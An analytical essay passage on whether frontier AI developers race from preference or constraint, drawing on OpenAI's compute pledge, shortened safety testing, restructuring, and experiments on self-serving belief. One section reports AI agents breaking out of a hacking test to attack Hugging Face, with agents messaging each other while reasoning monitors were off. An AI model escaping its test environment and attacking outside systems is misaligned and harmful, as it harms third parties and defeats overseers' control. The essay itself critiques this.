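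The motive matters because a greedy company can still want everyone to slow down. Gan's labs compete for commercial leadership and ignore everyone else's losses, yet each would vote for his common rule. So a developer that wants money isn't necessarily a deadlock developer. A desire for glory is more likely to make it one, because only one company can be first, and a leader who wants to be the one who built superhuman AI gains little from a slowdown that leaves someone else ahead. A leader who wants control might accept a common rule, but only one that keeps the technology away from people he distrusts.

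### The pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI gave it far less in its quarterly budgets, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

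The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled each year after the first, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2.5 percent of the total in the fourth year, and 5 percent would be about 0.6 percent.

OpenAI told a group of US senators in 2024 that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping it. The announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also said that the computing power was for solving the problem of controlling superintelligence, and that the new team's work was in addition to existing work to make products like ChatGPT safe. Counting product safety towards the 20 percent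 would be a very loose reading of the promise. OpenAI has until the middle of 2027 to fulfil it, so it hasn't technically broken it yet.

OpenAI may have had reasons other than wanting to win for leaving the team short of computing power. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they favoured testing the models under development over theorising about future ones, so they may have thought the team's research less useful. A feud is another possible reason. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to dismiss Altman, and five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse afterwards, though another said it had existed from the start. Competition is a poorer explanation than either of these, because OpenAI chose the 20 percent figure itself when it already had rivals and knew that chips were scarce.

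### Less time for testing

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for safety before releasing them. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o, released that May, into a single week. Some safety staff felt pressured to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already set. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

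In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine its latest models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition. OpenAI instead said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

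If automated tests find the same problems sooner, a shorter testing period is not a safety shortfall. The remark about GPT-4 suggests that people need time to find some problems. But there is stronger evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing than that rushing did harm, because nobody outside the company can say how many problems it missed in the later models.

A more recent case is easier to judge because the consequences are known. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later, and its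 systems for monitoring the agents' reasoning were not running on the tests involved. Part of the problem was that a team had noticed in May that agents were sending each other messages but didn't understand what this meant. That mistake isn't evidence of a preference for winning. But OpenAI chose to resume testing after three days, and it could have taken longer to decide.

The campaign also points out that OpenAI says in its voluntary Preparedness Framework that it works with outside testers, but says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them in the narrower framework it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaching the narrower framework. The difference suggests that OpenAI was reluctant to be held to the stronger wording, though any company's lawyers might advise it to promise less where promises are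 enforceable.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an unusual promise in its Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, because it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

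An assurance developer might make this promise, and in one respect it goes further, because OpenAI would give up the lead altogether. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. If critics say that it should have stepped aside for Anthropic by now, OpenAI can answer that the conditions haven't been met, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong.

The clause is still in OpenAI's Charter, but OpenAI left it out of its December 2024 proposal for a new corporate structure. The attorneys general of Delaware and California then made OpenAI adopt the whole Charter as a condition of allowing the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the clause would legally bind the new company only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, which it hasn't done. Altman's principles of April 2026 don't include the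 clause either. He writes that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is more cooperative than racing but doesn't commit OpenAI to stop. In September 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to explain how it would carry it out.

### From nonprofit to business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The table, based on the campaign's comparison, shows how much of this OpenAI proposed to give up in 2024 and how much it kept.

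| | Before | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes | No | Over safety decisions and the appointment of directors |
| Promise to stop competing | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |

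OpenAI's explanation was that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares. When a group of nonprofits and labour leaders petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, the company replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had serious misconceptions and that it remained committed to its founding principles.

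OpenAI needed capital, but it helped create its own deadline to restructure. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that the company raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it converted to a more traditional business. Those terms gave it a strong financial reason to convert. Before signing, it could have raised less or held out for other terms, though it might have fallen behind.

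The same article notes that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form. This has attracted more attention than it deserves, because the wording has changed often, as Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) shows, and the conditions of the restructuring matter more. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under those conditions, directors deciding about safety and security may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

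Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence against his claim. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But in September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had about a month left to name a second. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to want the company to move quickly, even though it is supposed to slow the company down.

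### How well the record fits the argument

The claim that developers chose speed each time is too strong. The committee's delays are counterexamples, even if nobody outside knows how long they lasted. OpenAI also says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 and that this put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. However, it stopped after a series of security breaches. Critics could instead say that OpenAI usually chose speed, which the record supports. But a company that usually chooses speed may still value safety a good deal, so this claim is weaker evidence that OpenAI would rather win.

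The claim about changing reasons is partly true. In 2018 OpenAI said it had to be at the frontier to influence AGI's effect on society. In 2026 Altman explained the company's huge purchases of computing power by its belief in "universal prosperity". In between, the company stopped describing itself as free of any need to make a financial return, and it kept building throughout. But the two reasons are compatible, and the company may have held both all along. The change would be more damaging if OpenAI had admitted that the first reason no longer applied and kept building anyway.

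More strikingly, OpenAI seldom blamed its rivals. It said that it was keeping the pledge on computing power, that its testing was thorough, and that its principles were intact. It cited outside pressure only for the restructuring, and that pressure concerned capital. The constraint explanation is supposed to account for why developers fall short, but in most of these cases OpenAI denied that it had fallen short.

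### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected the premise that choice alone can reveal preference. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he tells a joke about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the other choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The other asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the other asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, so his choice wouldn't have shown that he liked it better.

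Sen calls this commitment, which means acting on a duty or rule even when one would rather do something else. He had already applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma in 1973. Two prisoners who would each prefer to confess may both keep quiet out of loyalty. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their silence would wrongly conclude they were in an assurance game.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake with AI developers and take a sense of duty for a love of winning. A chief executive may race because he thinks he owes it to his investors, his staff or his country, while privately wishing that everyone would stop. Showing that he had an alternative doesn't fully answer Sen, because the polite boy had one too. But it does narrow the possibilities, since anyone who attributes the choice to duty has to name a duty that would explain it. A duty to investors might explain the restructuring.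 It is harder to think of a duty that required OpenAI to announce a pledge of computing power and then refuse its safety team's requests.

The objection also matters less to the public than to the executive. If his duty to investors always overrides safety, his regret doesn't make the public any safer.

### What markets hide

A theorem about markets raises a different difficulty. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (2011), the economist Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues proved that people who care about others can behave in a competitive market exactly as if they were selfish. A simple case shows why. Suppose a shopper's satisfaction is

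U = m(x) + aW

where x is the basket she buys, m(x) is what it is worth to her, W is how well everyone else is doing, and a is how much she cares about them. She is too small to affect prices, and she takes what others consume as given, so nothing she puts in her basket changes W. Whatever the value of a, she does best by buying the affordable basket with the highest m(x). A saint and a miser with the same tastes and income will buy the same things.

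The theorem applies beyond this formula, to anyone whose ranking of her own baskets doesn't depend on what other people have. This condition, called separability, rules out a shopper who enjoys her car less when her neighbour has to walk.

So a developer that bargains hard for chips, staff and customers may care about humanity as much as it claims. But the theorem holds only because the shopper can't affect W. A developer's speed, s, does change the danger to everybody else, so W becomes W(s), and a matters again because a developer that cares more about others will go slower. In Gan's model, even one lab's restraint made a catastrophe much less likely. A developer can still appeal to the theorem, but only if it shows that its restraint would change nothing because someone else would do what it held back from doing.

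### The choices that count

OpenAI's refusal to stay behind the frontier or raise less money is weak evidence even without these objections. Either step would mean being careful alone, which dilemma, deadlock and assurance developers all rank last, so all three would predictably refuse.

The shortened tests are better evidence. Months of extra testing for every model might have made OpenAI lose its place, but another week or two for GPT-4o probably wouldn't have. The pledge is better still, because OpenAI controlled the chips, had chosen the amount, and could have spread it over four years. In both cases OpenAI had a real alternative that directly affected other people's safety, so the market theorem doesn't excuse its choices. The promise to stop competing is weaker evidence, because OpenAI has never admitted that the conditions applied and re-adopted the Charter at the insistence of two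 attorneys general.

These choices show that OpenAI gave up some safety when keeping it would have required fairly little sacrifice. A company that wanted more safety than competition allowed should have kept it, so competitive pressure can't be the whole explanation. But the choices don't show whether OpenAI would rather all developers took care or all raced, which is the difference between the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock.

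OpenAI's restructuring is the most telling example. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control, including over safety decisions, and said it needed to raise money. The attorneys general made it keep directors who must ignore profit when deciding about safety, and a safety committee that can halt releases. Two months after the deal, according to Mint, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. OpenAI had offered to give up protections that turned out not to prevent this investment, though it may not have known in 2024 how much oversight investors would accept.

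## Explanations from belief, self-deception and selection

If OpenAI wrongly thought in 2024 that investors wouldn't accept the nonprofit's oversight, it offered to give up protections partly because of a mistake. Developers can also be mistaken, or just optimistic, about AI itself. A company that thinks its models are fairly safe may skip precautions without secretly wishing it could take them, and without putting winning ahead of people's lives. Its leaders may have weighed the evidence honestly, or they may have talked themselves into a convenient conclusion. They may also be in charge only because more worried people left or never applied.

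### How a belief about risk changes the game

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 and each has an even chance of it, so racing is worth 50 to each if nothing goes wrong. A catastrophe would cost each of them 200. If both are careful there is no risk, but the delay lowers what each expects from 50 to 40. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is p, and each expects

(1 − p) × 50 − p × 200 = 50 − 250p

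This is more than 40 if p is below 4 percent and less than 40 if p is higher. For the other two outcomes, suppose that a developer racing alone runs half the risk of catastrophe, p/2, and always wins the prize if it avoids one. Its expected payoff is then 100 − 150p, and its careful rival's is −100p.

| Outcome, seen by one developer | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes Fast, rival is Careful | 97 | 85 | 62.5 |
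| Both are Careful | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both go Fast | 45 | 25 | −12.5 |
| It is Careful, rival goes Fast | −2 | −10 | −25 |

At 2 percent the developers are in deadlock, and at 10 or 25 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They want exactly the same things in every column. So if a developer opposes a common rule, that shows it would rather both raced, but not that it cares little about safety. It may just think there is little danger to remove. (Above about 33 percent, a developer does better by being careful even if its rival races, which resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result about high risks.)

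The 4 percent threshold is the loss from delay (10) divided by the difference between winning 50 and losing 200 (250). It would be about half a percent if the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000, or 10 percent if the loss from delay were 25. Some people have reasons to dislike delay that are unrelated to beating rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

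The example also assumes that care removes all the risk. Suppose instead that racing carries a 10 percent risk and joint care only lowers it to 7 percent. Joint care is then worth about 23 and joint racing 25, so the developer prefers to race. A pessimist who thinks slowing down hardly helps can therefore rank the outcomes the same way an optimist does.

### What leaders say the risk is

A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts Musk's between 10 and 20 percent and Amodei's between 10 and 25 percent. *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that Amodei gave the 25 percent figure in September 2025, for the chance that things go "really, really badly". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but remains optimistic. Demis Hassabis,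 who runs Google DeepMind, says only that his estimate is not zero, according to the French article *Demis Hassabis parle de « Probabilité non nulle de désastre »*. His colleague Lila Ibrahim also told Fortune that hers is not zero and called any number "just guessing", according to *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026).

Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, puts the probability of doom at 10 to 20 percent but describes all such estimates as wild guesses.

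These figures are also overall estimates, which allow for the possibility that developers slow down, while p in the example is the chance of catastrophe if everyone races. If slowing down helps, p must be at least as high as the overall estimate. Musk's and Amodei's figures are well above the 4 percent threshold, so their p would be too, and someone with those beliefs and the example's values would want a common rule. Confidence that the risk is small therefore can't explain why their companies race, unless their values are very different from the example's.

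Elon Musk may value seeing powerful AI arrive, apart from any prize for developing it. After releasing a new model in July 2025, he said he expected AI to turn out well, but that even if it didn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

Belief better explains OpenAI's conduct. When Shontell asked Altman about a 10 percent chance of extinction this decade, he said he didn't know how anyone could estimate that. According to CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026), he added that "10 or eight or six" would be too much and that companies could avoid any such risk. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports his view that OpenAI has never taken a 10 percent risk, even though no lab has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems keep to human values. These views are consistent if he thinks existing models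 are too weak to end humanity.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week, perhaps partly because its leaders believed the model couldn't cause a catastrophe. It didn't cause one, but OpenAI had promised to test what its models could do, and its leaders' confidence was not a substitute for those tests.

Judging models one at a time can also hide the total risk. If a company releases 20 models and each has a half-percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 9.5 percent. Its leaders could honestly find every release acceptable and still take a total risk close to the one Altman rejects.

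### Whether the right choices make the risk very small

Amodei has moved away from giving a single number. In a September 2026 CNN interview, quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He said a figure like 10 percent makes AI sound like a roll of the dice, when the risk is very low on the right path and higher than that on the wrong one. In his November essay, he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at his company gave the higher estimate, also in September. That estimate is compatible with Amodei's claim if the researcher doubts that people will make the right choices.

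Amodei's claim supports building AI but not racing to build it. If racing carries a 10 percent risk and care lowers it to 1 percent, the outcome in the example is worth about 38 if everyone takes care and 25 if everyone races. The more good choices can achieve, the more a developer should want everyone to make them. Amodei does call for pacing. His claim would justify moving fast only if most of the right choices took little time.

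In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between countries. His argument depends on how soon researchers could learn, with high confidence, to align an AI much smarter than people. He doubts that they are only a year or two away, even with AI helping them. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

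Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but finds no explanation of why Anthropic could build much more powerful systems safely, or why Amodei would notice if it couldn't. He also says that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and setting an example. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it, which would show how Amodei sees the danger apart from how he sees his rivals.

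A belief that Amodei needs could still be true. But people are prone to believe what suits them, and experimenters have measured how much.

### Experiments on convenient beliefs

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of students negotiated over a real lawsuit. An injured motorcyclist in Texas had sued a driver for $100,000. One student represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of evidence. If they couldn't settle within 30 minutes, a judge's award decided the case, and delay cost them both money. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for a close guess, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate.

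When students knew their roles before they read the evidence, those representing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 higher on average than their opponents, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent failed to settle. Much of the bias therefore came from knowing which side they were on as they read the evidence.

Warning students about the bias didn't help, because they expected it to affect their opponents and not themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case did help, and in that experiment 4 percent of pairs who made a list failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of pairs who made none.

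People can also protect a comfortable belief by not checking it. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When participants saw these amounts, 74 percent chose the equal split. In another version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but chance had determined which option was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44 percent didn't. When the amounts matched the first version, only 38 percent chose the equal split.

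Those percentages come from just 19 people in the original version and 32 in the other. But a 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice*, combined results from more than 6,000 participants and found that about 40 percent avoided such information. Some of them may simply not have been paying attention.

### From students to executives

Executives know far more about AI than the students knew about Texas lawsuits, but experience doesn't remove the bias. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Xianghong Wang and Loewenstein asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to theirs. Teachers in the districts the unions listed earned on average about $700 a year more than teachers in the districts the boards listed.

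*Self-Persuasion* (2022), a study of competitive debaters by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, is closer to Mowshowitz's suspicion about Amodei. The debaters came to believe the side organisers had randomly assigned them. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of opposing arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Unlike the debaters, AI executives choose their side, and they argue for it for years.

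Executives also have much more money at stake. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sale of shares could value it at $2 trillion, which would make a 0.1% stake worth $2 billion. The experiments don't show that the bias grows in proportion to the money, and executives also have a strong reason to be right, since a catastrophe could kill them too. But the students were playing for a few dollars, so an executive wouldn't need a large shareholding to be biased, and running the company might be enough.

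If leaders were deceiving themselves about the overall danger, we would expect their estimates of it to be low. Musk's and Amodei's estimates are at least as high as the 5 to 10 percent medians in surveys of AI researchers. Both men also feared AI before they had AI companies to defend, much like the students who read the evidence before learning their roles.

Leaders' confidence that they can manage the danger is more suspect. Amodei says he came to believe that the risk depends on builders' choices while asking himself whether to work on AI at all. He was already working on it, and the belief allowed him to continue. Leaders may also be too ready to believe that they are more careful than their rivals, that those rivals would never slow down, or that a new model hasn't crossed a dangerous threshold. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's old promise gave staff a reason to convince themselves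 that a model hadn't crossed such a threshold.

OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack looks a little like not clicking the button. However, clicking was free and took a second, while monitoring and investigation take work, so haste or carelessness could explain the failure equally well. A developer that avoided information it could get with almost no effort or expense would be a better example of self-deception.

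### Which companies survive

Competition can produce reckless companies even if nobody in them is biased. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that a market keeps the firms that make a profit, whether by calculation or by luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had them could predict where people would still be driving later, without knowing the travellers' reasons.

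Frontier AI has a similar filter. Companies need enormous amounts of computing power, and those that move fast can more easily raise the money for it. If some founders are cautious and others aren't, the cautious ones may fall behind, leaving an industry made up mostly of fast-moving companies. Unlike the constraint explanation, this one doesn't require the remaining companies to feel any pressure, because they may have moved just as fast without it.

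Selection can begin before a company exists. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), consider several people who each judge whether an action would do more good than harm, when any one of them can take it alone. The most optimistic person is the most likely to act. If ten equally able people assess whether starting a frontier company is safe enough, and only the most hopeful one starts it, that founder will probably have underestimated the danger, even without any self-deception.

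Alchian's argument has limits here. He thought firms needed positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, so a successful company has some room to be careful. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, yet it is still among the leaders. The industry is also young and has few companies, so the market has had little time to eliminate any of them. Investors do much of the selecting, based on guesses about which companies will succeed.

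### Who stays inside them

When an institution is going wrong, people can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, applies this to AI staff, who gain the freedom to speak by leaving but lose access and influence. When worried people leave, the average level of worry falls among those who remain, without anyone changing their mind.

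Suppose half of a company's researchers are worried about catastrophe. Each year 20 percent of the worried researchers and 5 percent of the others leave, and half of their replacements are worried. After five years, 35 percent of the researchers are worried, and the share eventually settles at 20 percent. To keep the share at half, the company would need four of every five recruits to be worried.

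Selection is harsher for leaders. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and he returned, three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. They had complained about his candour and had not accused him of neglecting safety, but any later director could see that most of those who tried to remove him had lost their seats.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an earlier split at OpenAI, where Amodei led a faction that favoured safety and usually lost to one that favoured business. Amodei's faction left and founded Anthropic. In this case the people who favoured safety moved to another company, but their departure also gave OpenAI a new competitor. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs.

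Alexander also gives evidence that selection hasn't removed worried people from the industry. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He says people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them. They don't seem much less likely to either, though those who speak publicly may not be typical. Selection may favour a willingness to build AI despite the fear.

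### Whether sincerity matters

A sincere leader is easier to predict than an insincere one only if his beliefs can change what the company does. Someone who honestly thinks the risk is small should slow down when he learns that it is larger, whereas a self-deceived leader would find reasons to dismiss the same evidence. Amodei's conduct in 2026 partly fits the sincere case, since he wrote in September that recent months had convinced him to slow the pace, and Anthropic later delayed a model. Where selection is strong, a leader's sincerity hardly matters, because if he slows down, his investors may replace him or his company may lose its place. Knowing who can dismiss the chief executive of such a company is more useful for predicting what it will do than knowing what he believes.

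Sincerity is also a poor reason for trust when a promise depends on the promiser's own judgement. Altman told Shontell that he would stand up to his investors if OpenAI had to stop, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if he came to think that safe AI was impossible. Both may be sincere, but each would first have to recognise that it was time to stop, against his own interests and after years of arguing that his company could handle the danger. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, most people behaved fairly when they couldn't avoid seeing the consequences. If a leader is deceiving himself, outside evaluators could have a similar effect by reporting dangers he would rather not examine. If he already knows and doesn't care, someone else would need the power to stop him.

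People usually excuse honest mistakes, and nobody is at fault merely for being the optimist who got the job. But the philosopher W. K. Clifford thought that sincerity is sometimes no excuse. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he imagined a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy. Repairs would be expensive, so he reminds himself of its many safe voyages until he sincerely believes it will make another. The ship sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

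## Whether someone else would build it, and whether that excuses

Clifford's shipowner could have tried another defence. If he had kept his ship in port, he might have said, the passengers would have sailed with a rival whose ship was worse. This is a replacement argument, the claim that abstaining changes nothing, or makes things worse, because someone else will do the same thing. Frontier developers use one to explain why they are building a technology they fear:

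1. Powerful AI will arrive at about the same time whether or not our company helps to build it.
2. If we stay out, a less careful developer will take our place.
3. A company at the frontier can influence its rivals and governments.
4. So by taking part, we lower the risk.

The conclusion is stronger than an excuse needs to be. A developer that accepts all four statements thinks it is doing good, whereas someone who says "it makes no difference" wants to escape blame.

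Whether a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe depends largely on whether it replaces another developer or adds to the number of developers. Suppose two companies are already building powerful AI, each adding 5 percentage points to the risk, and a more careful company would add 3. If it replaces a third company that would have added 5, the total is 13 points instead of 15. If there would have been no third company, the total is 13 instead of 10, and the careful company raises the risk unless its influence cuts the risk from each of the other two by more than 1.5 points.

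### From Google to China

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and more fully in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", started by Y Combinator, the investment firm he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like start-up employees. That November, according to emails OpenAI has since published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

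Altman's reasoning leaves out the possibility that somebody might slow AI down even if nobody can stop it, and that a new competitor might speed it up. He also didn't explain, in that part of the email, why Google would be worse than anyone else.

By 2023 Musk was applying similar reasoning to Altman. Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that the two men agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that served human interests. In between, Amodei's faction had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Amodei says the theory behind it is that building AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

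People who worry that someone else would build advanced AI now often mean China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI, in 2021 and 2022, became a concern about China in particular. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei as saying flatly, in an earlier essay, that others will go ahead regardless.

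A developer that names a new rival may be acting in good faith, because the rivals did change. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company now could too. But if a developer can always name a new rival when the old one becomes less frightening, its argument is very hard to disprove in general, so each version has to be checked separately.

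### Whether AI would have come at the same time

The claim about timing was more plausible before so many people acted on it. Each new company gave investors another place to put their money and existing companies another competitor to worry about, and it bid for the same researchers. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out after Altman heard about Anthropic's chatbot. Altman had wanted someone to beat Google, and within eight years his company's chatbot had made Google hurry too. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's backer Microsoft, told The Verge in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

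Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, makes a similar accusation against Anthropic. He led a research infrastructure team there and resigned partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. He thinks Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and by helping China through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He doesn't say how large any of these effects was, but their direction is consistent with Gan's model, in which each lab races harder as the number of labs grows.

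A defender of the companies can answer that the ingredients were already available and somebody would surely have put them together. DeepMind was trying to build general AI before OpenAI existed, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and chips kept improving. But somebody else might have taken a few years longer, and Amodei himself believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

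Amodei's partial answer is that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. If he is right, a company that sped up the early years brought the dangerous period forward without making it shorter, though it left governments less time to prepare. That helps defend what Anthropic did in 2022 or 2023, but it does little to defend what the company does now, because Amodei thinks extra time would now be valuable and concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

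Anthropic's claims about stopping alone also vary in strength. Kaplan said that it wouldn't help anyone. An Anthropic report, as Fudan University summarises it, said that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. The report's claim is easier to believe, and it fits Gan's result that one lab's restraint would achieve about a quarter of what a common rule would. But a pause by one lab could still accomplish a lot, even if a coordinated pause would accomplish much more.

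### Who would take the company's place

The claim that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it has some support. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long criticism of the company, grants that its models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. Amodei says that incidents like the Hugging Face attack have also happened at Anthropic, but were less severe. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, thinks some Western labs would be more responsible than others with dangerous technology, though he says in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change.

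If Anthropic stopped, its customers, chips and researchers would go to several developers, so the fair comparison is with the average of those developers rather than the worst. Some of its researchers might continue doing safety work elsewhere.

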